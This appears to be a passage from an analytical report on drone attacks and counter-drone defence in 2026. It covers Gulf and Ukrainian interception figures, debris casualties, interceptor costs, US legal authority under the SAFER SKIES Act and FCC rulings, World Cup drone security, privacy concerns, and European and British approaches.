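The definitions also differ between reports. Binnie reported that some of those 14 drones fell into the sea, but the total published a day later lists all 35 as fallen within the country. The 57 drones in the last row are therefore probably an upper limit on how many hit land.

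The later totals are less useful because they may include drones that got through. Emarat Al Youm's *UAE air defences deal with 12 ballistic missiles and 3 cruise missiles* (2026) reported that the UAE had "dealt with" 2,260 drones, 549 ballistic missiles and 29 cruise missiles by 4 May. In early March, the ministry had used the same phrase for all 541 drones it had detected, including the 35 that got through. If the phrase kept that meaning and about 7 percent of drones still got through, roughly 160 had done so by May. This is only a rough estimate, since the defences may have changed a good deal in two months.

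Other Gulf states published even less. Kuwait gave a single figure of 384 drones "monitored and intercepted", and Bahrain listed 91 destroyed. Neither said how many got through. Qatar reported intercepting 24 of the 39 drones it detected, only 62 percent, but at most 15 got through, compared with 57 in the UAE. A country's interception rate is therefore a poor measure of how many impacts its cities suffered.

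By 10 June the Gulf states had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026). The statement did not include the number launched, so the interception rate can't be calculated from it.

### Deaths and injuries from debris

On the first day of the attacks, falling debris killed a civilian in a residential area of the UAE after air defences intercepted ballistic missiles, according to Kyiv Post's *Iranian Missile Attacks Kill One in UAE*. That night, air defences intercepted a drone heading for Zayed International Airport in Abu Dhabi. The debris killed one person and injured seven, according to NewsX, an Indian news channel.

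Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian harm in wars, lists two people injured on 1 March when drone debris fell on the grounds of two houses in Dubai. It also recorded the death of Ismail Salim Khan, a Pakistani labourer, on 17 March. Debris from a ballistic missile struck him about 20 metres from the shelter he was running to in Abu Dhabi. Airwars also collected reports that missile debris injured four people in Riyadh on 18 March.

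| Date | Place | Weapon intercepted | Killed | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Residential area, UAE | Ballistic missiles | 1 | None reported |
| 28 February–1 March | Zayed International Airport | Drone | 1 | 7 |
| 1 March | Two houses in Dubai | Drones | 0 | 2 |
| 17 March | Baniyas, Abu Dhabi | Ballistic missile | 1 | None reported |
| 18 March | Riyadh | Ballistic missile | 0 | 4 |

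In these five incidents, drone debris killed one person and injured nine, and missile debris killed two and injured four. The list is not complete. The UAE's total up to 4 May was 13 dead, including three linked to the armed forces, and 227 injured, but it does not distinguish drones from missiles or direct hits from debris.

Binnie attributed three deaths and 58 injuries to the 21 drones that hit civilian targets on 1 March. By then the authorities had already reported two deaths from debris, one at the airport and one in the residential area. If the ministry's total of three included them, debris from successful interceptions caused two of the first three deaths.

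Debris from intercepted drones is dangerous, but a direct hit on a terminal would probably have been far worse. Binnie reported that, according to the UAE, a Shahed-136 carries a 50-kilogram warhead. By the evening of 1 March, the UAE had intercepted 506 drones, and the known incidents include one death from their debris. Many of those interceptions probably took place over the sea or open desert, so defenders should expect a higher toll when they intercept drones over a dense district.

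Responsibility is also hard to assign. Airwars graded the Dubai case "contested" because it was unclear whether the drones or the interception caused the injuries.

### Airports, ports and hotels

Debris also damaged property that the attackers may not have targeted. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer, it started fires at Dubai landmarks. Flames climbed the front of the Burj Al Arab hotel, and a fire burned outside another hotel on the Palm Jumeirah, an artificial island. MEED, a Middle East business publication, reported that debris from an interception set fire to a berth at Jebel Ali, the city's main seaport. Nobody was hurt there.

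Dubai's airports suspended operations on the first day. Dubai International was damaged, and four of its employees were injured. On 11 March, two drones fell near Dubai International and injured four more people, according to Arab News' *Drones injure 4 near Dubai airport, Iran hits Omani port* (2026). Airwars says these drones crashed, so the injuries should be counted separately from those caused by debris. On the same day, interceptions caused a fire at Abu Dhabi's old airport, and drones set fire to oil storage tanks at the port of Salalah in Oman.

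An airport can therefore lose a day's traffic even if the defences stop every drone. Schools and universities across the UAE also moved their classes online.

### The cost of an interception

CSIS argues that Iran used the drones less to destroy things than to disrupt daily life and make the defenders spend expensive missiles on cheap targets. A Patriot, an American air defence missile, costs about $4 million. The UAE intercepted 755 drones in the four days to 3 March, and using one Patriot for each would have cost about $3 billion. Fighter jets shot down some of the drones, but the UAE also had to save air defence missiles for the ballistic missiles that arrived at the same time.

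Ukraine had faced the same problem for longer and had found a cheaper defense. Its interceptor drones are small, fast aircraft that a pilot on the ground steers by camera, and they usually cost $2,000 to $4,000 each. Ukraine produced more than 100,000 of them in 2025, according to Ukrainian officials cited by CSIS. It uses them against cheap drones so that it can save its Patriots for missiles.

An interception costs more than a single interceptor drone, because many interceptors miss. According to United24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet, interceptor drones flew about 6,300 sorties in February 2026 and destroyed more than 1,500 Russian drones, or about one for every four sorties. Even if every interceptor were lost, each interception would cost between $8,400 and $16,800, less than 1/200 of the price of a Patriot missile.

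CSIS gives a much higher success rate of more than 60 percent, also from Ukrainian officials. The two figures probably count different things. A sortie in which the pilot never finds a target is a failure in the February figure, but may not count as an attempt in the CSIS figure. The lower figure is safer for a city deciding how many interceptors to buy. It is also far below the 100 percent success rate assumed in the models for positioning defending drones.

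Cheap interceptors need many people to operate them. If one sortie in four succeeded, stopping the 755 drones sent against the UAE would have taken about 3,200 sorties in four days. CSIS notes that Ukraine's results depend on many trained pilots in specialised units, and on software that combines radar, microphone and camera data into one picture.

### Interceptor drones over Kyiv

By the end of winter, interceptor drones were responsible for about a third of the drones that Ukraine shot down, according to the air force commander quoted in *Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026). Around Kyiv, their share was more than 70 percent in February, according to Oleksandr Syrskyi, then the commander-in-chief, cited in *Over 70% of Russian attack drones in Kyiv downed by interceptor drones* (Levytska, 2026). This is most likely a share of the drones shot down, not of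 all attacking drones.

The national figure is consistent with the other numbers, since the KAS data imply that Ukraine intercepted roughly 4,400 drones in February, and 1,500 is about a third of that. However, the figures probably all come from the Ukrainian military, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

The use of interceptor drones expanded quickly in the spring. They destroyed more than 3,500 drones in May, most of those shot down, according to Syrskyi, as quoted by Shpodareva (2026) in *Syrskyi*. The overall interception rate had already risen from 80.2 percent in December to 90 percent in March, during record attacks, roughly halving the share of drones and missiles that got through, according to Kossov (2026) in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*. The defence ministry credited both new air defence systems and improvements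 to existing ones, so interceptor drones were only part of the reason.

Bad weather is a serious weakness of interceptor drones. Kyiv Independent's *Winter has grounded Ukraine's interceptor drones, gutting Kyiv's air defense* (2026) is hard to reconcile with Syrskyi's claim that performance had not dropped in February despite much worse weather. Both could be partly right if interceptors did badly on some nights and well on others. KAS found that the national interception rate varied between 72 and 94 percent that month. A city that relies on pilots who steer interceptors by camera needs another defense for fog, snow and low cloud.

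### Jet-powered drones

Russia responded with faster drones. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that it launched about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July. They blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for not anticipating the shift. Propeller-driven interceptors struggle to catch jet-powered drones, and the gap between drones launched and drones shot down began to widen.

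| Period | Jet-powered drones stopped | Other drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| September | About 55% | Not given |
| October | 66% | 89% |
| One week in late November | 77% | 91% |
| Early December | 80% | 95% or more |

The September and December figures come from *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026), the October figures from *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026), and the November figures from *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026). Shortly before the end of October, the General Staff gave a lower interception rate for that month, nearly 60 percent, but for only one type of jet drone (Murdoch, 2026, *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia’s Geran-4 jet drones, General Staff says*).

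The interception rate for jet drones rose every month, but at first the number getting through did not fall. Russia launched 2,730 jet drones in September, and about 1,230 got through. The October report gives only a combined total, 4,859 destroyed out of 6,473, but together with the two interception rates this implies about 3,900 jet drones. About 1,330 of them got through, even though Ukraine stopped a much larger share than in September. In the late November week 255 got through, somewhat below October's weekly average of about 300.

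Jet drones also brought back the cost problem. F-16 fighters account for 40 percent of the jet drones that Ukraine shoots down, and Mykhailo Drapatyi, the current commander-in-chief, said Ukraine has trouble getting enough air-to-air missiles for them. He called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation for us". Officials who admit failure are usually more believable than officials who boast, but Ukraine depends on other countries for these missiles, so it has a reason to stress the shortage.

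Civilian deaths have risen despite the better rates. The United Nations found that they were 95 percent higher in October 2026 than in October 2025, Fenbert reported. Ballistic missiles caused part of that increase.

### What carries over to swarms

The arithmetic applies to any large group of drones, whether or not they coordinate, and so do the problems of falling debris, expensive missiles and the need for many trained operators.

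The interception rates alone don't show how dangerous a swarm would be, because a swarm could adjust to its losses. Suppose ten drones each head for a different building and the defence has a 93 percent chance of stopping each one. Any one building then has a 7 percent chance of being hit. If the surviving drones could divide up the buildings again after the losses, there would be a 52 percent chance that at least one was left to attack the most important building.

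Small drones launched nearby, as in Operation Spider's Web, leave hardly any time to react, whereas a Shahed-136 takes about 33 minutes to cover 100 kilometres. The UAE and Ukraine also used fighter jets and national radar networks, which no city police force has. But small drones carry much less than 50 kilograms, so each one that gets through does less damage.

Crowded skies cause mistakes in either kind of attack. During the first week, Kuwait's air defences shot down three American F-15E fighter jets after mistaking them for hostile aircraft. A city that sent up dozens of interceptor drones against a swarm would have to tell the two groups apart at close range, possibly with police helicopters and air ambulances in the same airspace.

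## Laws, training and the 2026 World Cup: who may stop a drone over a city

Armed forces decide which drones to shoot down in Ukraine and the Gulf, but in 2025 hardly anyone had the legal power to stop a drone over an American city. On 13 October 2025 the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, a non-profit organisation, ran a three-hour exercise in Grand Forks, North Dakota, to see how a town would cope with a simulated attack by several swarms. No drones flew; officials, power companies, a university and private firms talked through their decisions in four teams, representing an air base, an electricity supplier, a university and a city government. They responded first to vague warnings, then to the attack, and then to the aftermath while another attack was still possible.

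Detection was a serious gap, which left the teams unable to tell whether a reported sighting was a drone, a bird or another aircraft, or whether a drone's pilot was a hobbyist or an attacker. Nobody had mapped what normally flies over the area, so an unusual flight would not stand out. The participants were also unsure which sensors the law let them use.

A team that identified a hostile drone usually had no legal power to stop it. Only the departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security could stop drones, and only at certain sites. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law pointed out that some of the Justice and Homeland Security powers had expired on 30 September, so neither department could then protect sporting events from drones. Its December report asked the FAA to map normal drone traffic and share the results with local officials. It also advised towns to include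 drones in their ordinary emergency plans, so that crowd control, ambulances and public announcements would not depend on a separate drone specialist.

The organisers wrote a scenario in which the attack succeeds, so the responders' failure doesn't show how likely such an attack is. DroneShield, which makes drone jammers, also helped to sponsor the event, but the legal gaps were real.

### American law before December 2025

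A police officer who jammed a drone in 2025 risked breaking several federal laws. The law against destroying aircraft also covers drones, and using software to read a drone's control signal may count as wiretapping. In 2018 Congress exempted the Departments of Justice and Homeland Security from these laws for certain missions, such as protecting major events.

Hardee and Torphy (2025), in *Securing the Skies*, their Senate testimony for the Justice Department and the FBI, described gaps in the 2018 law. It gave no permanent protection to civilian airports or power plants. The departments could not take over each other's missions, so the FBI might not be able to use its equipment to defend a military base. State and local police had no exemption. Congress had extended the law 12 times without changing it. Willoughby (2025), in *Securing the Skies*, testimony for Homeland Security at the same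 hearing, said the short extensions made it hard to plan and pay for new programmes.

Federal teams could cover very few events. Stadiums and other venues had asked the FBI and Homeland Security for help 121,000 times since 2018 and received it 77 times, according to CSIS's *Playbook or Rental?* (2026).

The Justice Department and the FBI have given Congress two different sets of totals for the period since 2018. Wiegmann and Wheeler (2024) gave the first in *Safeguarding the Homeland from Unmanned Aerial Systems*, and Hardee and Torphy gave the second seven months later.

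| Total since 2018 | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| FBI operations at events | 139 | 73 |
| Drones flying illegally | 1,624 | 1,210 |
| Pilots located | 500 | 377 |
| Attempts to stop a drone by technical means | 129 | 173 |

The FBI must have changed what it counted, because a running total cannot fall. Both statements say that the operations covered 0.05 percent of more than 240,000 eligible events. That fits 139 operations but not 73, which would be about 0.03 percent. CSIS's 77 is probably an update of the lower count. On any of these figures, federal teams protected fewer than one event in a thousand. Homeland Security's nearly 1,500 deployments of counter-drone equipment since 2019 included other missions, such as guarding the border and federal buildings.

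By both counts, the FBI also found the pilot in fewer than a third of cases, so it could not ask the pilot to land most of the drones it detected.

### What the SAFER SKIES Act changed

President Trump signed the SAFER SKIES Act on 18 December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. It lets trained state, local, tribal and territorial police and prison officers stop drones that pose a credible threat, if they use approved equipment. It also extended federal powers beyond listed sites and made a second violation of national defence airspace a felony, according to The Droning Company's *Safer Skies Act Signed Into Law* (2025).

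The power became usable only on 1 July 2026, when the departments of Justice and Homeland Security put an interim rule into force before the public could comment. The departments argued that drone incursions were increasing too quickly to wait, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule on How Local Law Enforcement Can Take*.

The rule has two levels of certification. An officer who only wants to detect drones and warn their pilots takes a free online course and a test. An officer who wants to stop drones has to attend a two-week course at the FBI's training centre in Huntsville, Alabama. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions to Counter Unmanned* (2026) describes the other requirements. A police force that wants to stop drones has to:

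1. adopt a written policy and name an official who approves operations;
2. have that official sign a plan for the event, including an assessment of the risks (a permanent site such as a prison can have a plan that lasts up to 365 days);
3. notify the FBI in advance through an online portal;
4. decide, before acting, that there is a credible threat and that the response is proportionate to it;
5. tell the FAA within five minutes of switching on equipment that can stop a drone;
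6. report what happened, including unintended effects, within 48 hours.

A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers 4.5 kilometres in five minutes, so the FAA may hear about an interception after it is over. Protecting other aircraft therefore depends mostly on the plan and the advance notice. This is still an improvement on El Paso in February, where the FAA learned enough about a planned laser test to object but could only close the airspace.

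The fourth requirement is reasonable for one drone but hard to meet when ten arrive at once.

### Permission to transmit

The interim rule did not settle whether local police could use radio equipment. A jammer transmits on frequencies that belong to other users, and section 333 of the Communications Act forbids anyone to interfere deliberately with licensed radio communications. On 2 July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to remove these obstacles with four decisions, which it summarised in the FCC's *Supporting State, Local, and Tribal Efforts to Counter Drone Threats*:

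- Manufacturers may sell and import approved counter-drone systems before the FCC has certified them.
- Trained police and prison officers may transmit with approved systems anywhere in the country for 180 days.
- Officers who jam drones under the SAFER SKIES Act do not break section 333.
- Companies may test jammers on their own drones under an experimental licence.

The 180 days end on 29 December 2026 if they run from the date of the decision. After that, police will need an extension or a new permission to transmit.

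CTIA, which represents American mobile phone companies, asked the FCC in August to reconsider all four decisions. According to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026), CTIA wants police to contact affected phone companies before using a jammer, and someone on hand who can switch the jammer off when it causes interference. It would prefer the FCC to start with a small, closely monitored trial.

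CTIA also disputes the legal reasoning. The FCC held that the federal government's exemption from section 333 extends to local officers, because they work within a programme that federal agencies supervise. CTIA replies that the interim rule describes local forces as acting independently, and that Congress chose not to exempt them. If CTIA is right, an officer could follow every step of the interim rule and still break radio law. The FCC relies on the training, the reporting and the list of approved equipment, which guard against careless use but do not show how far a jammer's signal reaches in a crowded street. A trial would measure that, so CTIA's request for one is stronger than its request to undo the rulings. The FCC took comments on the petitions until 29 September.

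### Equipment for the stadiums

The World Cup in June and July 2026 brought 78 matches to 11 American cities over 39 days. No-fly zones covered the airspace within three and a half miles of each stadium, up to 3,000 feet, with smaller zones around fan festivals. A pilot who ignored them risked a fine of up to $100,000.

Officials told CSIS that they had about 90 seconds to decide what to do after detecting a drone. A consumer drone flies about a mile in that time, which suggests that sensors often picked up drones well inside the no-fly zone. Over a packed stadium, there was also nowhere safe to divert a drone.

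Two of the systems publicly known to have been chosen for the World Cup can stop a drone without dropping wreckage on spectators or jamming their phones. Fortem's interceptor drone, the only one of the known systems that stops a drone physically, fires a tethered net and tows its catch away. Sentrycs's system takes control of a drone through its communication protocol and lands it at a chosen spot. The Miami Herald reported that the FBI took control of drones near the stadium in Inglewood, outside Los Angeles, more than once and brought them to the ground.

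Some police forces had jammers, including Kansas City's, which bought hand-held ones with part of a $14 million federal grant, according to Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026). By 18 June the FBI had detected 22 drones in the city's no-fly zones and seized 16.

The FBI commanded the defence against drones in Los Angeles, Miami and New York, and parts of Homeland Security covered the other eight cities. The interim rule was not yet in force when the tournament began, so sixty state and local officers who had completed the FBI course became temporary federal officers and could act only under federal supervision.

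CSIS's list puts Dallas under Homeland Security, but the FBI ran the joint operations centre there, according to FedScoop's *Drones in Dallas* (2026). The Dallas police usually spotted an intruding drone first and used their own drones to help the FBI find its pilot. They had no authority to seize the drone, so the FBI did that with help from federal air marshals, who normally guard passenger flights. This process works when the pilot is nearby, but it would be slow against several drones whose pilot was far away or absent.

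Homeland Security had also warned in May that counter-drone systems from different agencies could interfere with each other if nobody coordinated them. The coordination was still unfinished when the matches began, according to CSIS.

### Seven hundred seized drones

Putman reported that the FBI seized more than 700 of the roughly 1,600 drones it detected around the stadiums. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, said "we took down over 700 drones" in the Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts During FIFA* (2026). His wording probably overstates what the equipment did, because officers in Dallas often found the pilot first, and a drone can be seized after its owner lands it and hands it over. New York's police counted seized drones together with those stopped in flight, reporting 97 "seized or mitigated" by early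 July, according to DroneDJ (2026). No agency has published how many drones it stopped in flight.

Very few of the pilots meant harm. More than 90 of the seizures were in Dallas, where the FBI's office said pilots were often unaware of the restrictions. At least one person faced a criminal charge. No major security incident occurred at the tournament.

The total also looks smaller when it is spread over the whole operation. If the 1,600 drones had arrived evenly, each city would have dealt with fewer than four a day:

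1,600 / (39 × 11) ≈ 3.7

Paris recorded an average of six unauthorised drones a day during the 2024 Olympics. At the World Cup, most drone seizures in Dallas fell on match days. But none of the public accounts describes a coordinated group, and a tethered net or a protocol takeover can stop a few separate drones in an evening.

The tournament was therefore a good test of whether police could find careless pilots and coordinate several agencies for six weeks, but it hardly tested defenses against an attack. CSIS notes that the command structure had faced only hobbyists. Radio receivers would not have detected a drone controlled through a cable, and protocol takeover would not have stopped it. The total of roughly 1,600 drones excludes any that the sensors missed, so the seizure rate of about 44 percent may be too high.

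An Iran-linked group claimed in the first week to have broken into the FBI's counter-drone video feeds. The security company that had publicised the claim found that the supposed proof was marketing footage from 2024, so the defence did not face a real intrusion of that kind either.

### The charges over a White House event

On 16 June 2026 federal prosecutors unsealed a criminal complaint accusing five men of plotting to fly drones carrying explosives over an Ultimate Fighting Championship event at the White House, according to CSIS. The event was held to celebrate the country's 250th anniversary. A court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

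If the allegations are true, five people planned to attack a crowd, the kind of target the stadium defences were meant to protect. Some earlier American cases involved lone plotters, but a group of five would still be far from an organisation that could build a true swarm. In another case, Edward Kelley received a life sentence after a jury convicted him in November 2024 of conspiring to murder federal employees, partly with drones.

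Hardee and Torphy list several such plots that they say the Justice Department disrupted. This fits Paterson and Khalil's finding that investigators usually made arrests before a drone took off.

### New York acts alone

On 21 August 2026 New York's police commissioner, Jessica Tisch, announced that the city's officers would stop unauthorised drones over the US Open tennis tournament without federal help. She said no state or local agency had done this before (Kost, 2026, *NYPD says it will shoot down unauthorized drones over US Open*). During the World Cup, the same team had worked alongside federal officers.

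New York could do this because it had prepared for longer than most cities. The police had announced a permanent counter-drone unit in May, and the city was spending $6.5 million on equipment, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The FIFA World Cup*. The event was also fairly easy to start with, with a fixed site and about 1.2 million visitors expected over a few weeks. Tisch knew of no specific credible threat to it.

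Few other forces can follow soon. By 1 July the FBI's centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies to stop drones. An agency with only one certified officer has no cover when that officer is off duty. The FBI expects to train 250 more officers by the end of the next fiscal year, FedScoop reported. If agencies keep sending the same average number of officers, that would add fewer than 200 agencies.

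Demand for training is much higher. The Homeland Security secretary told Congress in June that more people wanted to attend the centre than it could hold, and Los Angeles will need trained officers for the 2028 Olympics. The National Football League counted 2,845 drone incidents in 2023, compared with about a dozen in the 2017 season, though better detection probably explains part of the rise.

On 6 October, 29 governors from both parties asked the federal government for more counter-drone training places and for regional courses that would reduce travel costs and lost working time, according to *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement* (Walsh, 2026). They also want wider access for National Guard members and a separate course for prison staff. The interim rule already offers a shortened course for officers who work only in prisons, so the governors' request is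 partly about what that course should cover, such as how to collect evidence. Prisons have a strong case, since federal prisons reported 23 drone incidents in 2018 and 479 in 2024. However, they also installed detection systems at 64 of their 121 sites between 2021 and 2024, which made them better at noticing drones.

Crenshaw and Roberti (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, similarly called the single training site an unnecessary bottleneck. The rule allows the attorney general to approve other sites that teach the FBI's curriculum, and the Chamber wants the final rule to require them. This seems the most practical of the proposals, because it would increase training capacity without lowering the standard.

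Money may become the next constraint. The government awarded host states $250 million for counter-drone equipment, but the grants will not cover upkeep after they end in September 2028. CSIS therefore asks whether the country's defence will last beyond the six-week tournament. New York's permanent unit suggests that it will, but it is unclear whether smaller host cities will pay to maintain their equipment and keep their officers certified.

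A second exercise by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, held in Detroit in 2026, suggests that the new law alone had changed little. More than 80 American and Canadian participants responded to a simulated attack that lasted just over seven minutes. They again named detection as the greatest obstacle, and many local officials were frustrated by limited access to training. The exercise took place before the interim rule came out, so its results reflect the new system's slow start and not how the rule works. Unlike the Grand Forks exercise, it also raised the problem that American and Canadian agencies have different powers and procedures for a drone that crosses the border.

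### Privacy, protest and detection

In May 2025, before Congress passed the law, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the American Civil Liberties Union and two other groups accepted that the government has legitimate security needs, but warned that it could use the powers against journalists and activists who fly drones (EPIC, 2025). A drone is often the only way to film a large protest or a police operation from above. McKinney's article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, *Please Drone Responsibly*, listed the groups' demands, which included using the least invasive method available, limiting how long agencies keep data, giving people a remedy when officers act wrongly, and letting the powers expire unless Congress renews them.

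In reply to the privacy concern, the officials Wiegmann and Wheeler had said that the Justice Department's systems collect a drone's model and serial number, its position, its controller's position and its take-off point. The systems do not read text messages, emails or search histories and cannot listen to phone calls. This answers the fear of general eavesdropping, but not the groups' main concern, which is that the controller's position shows police exactly where a journalist flying a drone is standing.

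Willoughby said that none of Homeland Security's deployments had infringed constitutional rights to free speech or against unreasonable searches. This is the department's own assessment, and outsiders have little information to check it.

The law and the interim rule meet some of the demands. The powers expire in 2031, as Unmanned Airspace's *Simulated drone swarm attack reveals gaps in C-UAS detection and mitigation* (2025) reported while Congress was debating them. Responses must be proportionate, and the rule limits how long agencies keep information. It also forbids officers to use the powers "solely" to disrupt people exercising their right to free speech. Because of the word "solely", an officer who wants to ground a journalist's drone at a protest can usually cite safety as a second reason, since any drone above a crowd could fall on it.

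The Congressional Research Service's summary of the rule mentions no procedure for a drone owner to challenge a wrongful seizure. Only authorised users can see the list of approved systems, through an FBI portal. Secrecy about specific products makes sense because an attacker could plan around them, but it prevents journalists and phone companies from judging what police may use near them.

The rules on detection are unclear for businesses. The interim rule lists cameras, microphones and radar as needing no special authority, but omits radio receivers. Crenshaw and Roberti fear that power plants and other private sites will stop using receivers they have long relied on to locate drones. Yet the FAA has separately proposed requiring sites that want a drone flight restriction to receive the identification signals that drones broadcast, which is a form of radio detection. The departments could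 resolve this conflict by stating which radio signals a private site may receive. Until they do, some owners of the sites that Grand Forks and Detroit found most exposed may do less to detect drones.

### Europe and Britain

European governments faced the same questions after drone sightings shut several airports in the autumn of 2025. Copenhagen and Oslo both closed for hours on the night of 22 September, and Munich stopped flights on two nights in early October. Even an unconfirmed sighting can stop airport traffic, so the lack of reliable detection, which also troubled the teams in Grand Forks, is expensive even when no drone is there.

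In October 2025 the German cabinet approved a draft law to let the federal police shoot down drones. The European Commission's defence plan of the same month set out a European Drone Defence Initiative, meant to start operating by the end of 2026 and to be complete a year later. Its main purpose is to defend against military drones, and member states remain responsible for their own police, so a city's protection still depends on national law.

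Britain gave its police powers over drones earlier than the United States did. Under the Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021, an officer who suspects that a drone is involved in a crime can order the pilot to land it, and can stop and search people for drones in some circumstances. These powers suit the careless pilots who cause most incidents, but officers have to find the pilot first. London's police had counter-drone equipment at the coronation in 2023, more than two years before an American city force could legally have stopped a drone. In October 2025 the British government said it would let soldiers shoot down drones near military bases, a power that would not extend to city streets.

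The three systems are most alike in their rules on drone identification. The United States requires most drones to broadcast their identity and position, the European Union has required it for most newer models since January 2024, and Britain began to do so in January 2026, with many older drones to follow in 2028. These broadcasts help police tell a lawful delivery from an unknown aircraft, which would have helped the teams in Grand Forks. They help much less against an attacker, who can fly a drone that doesn't broadcast.
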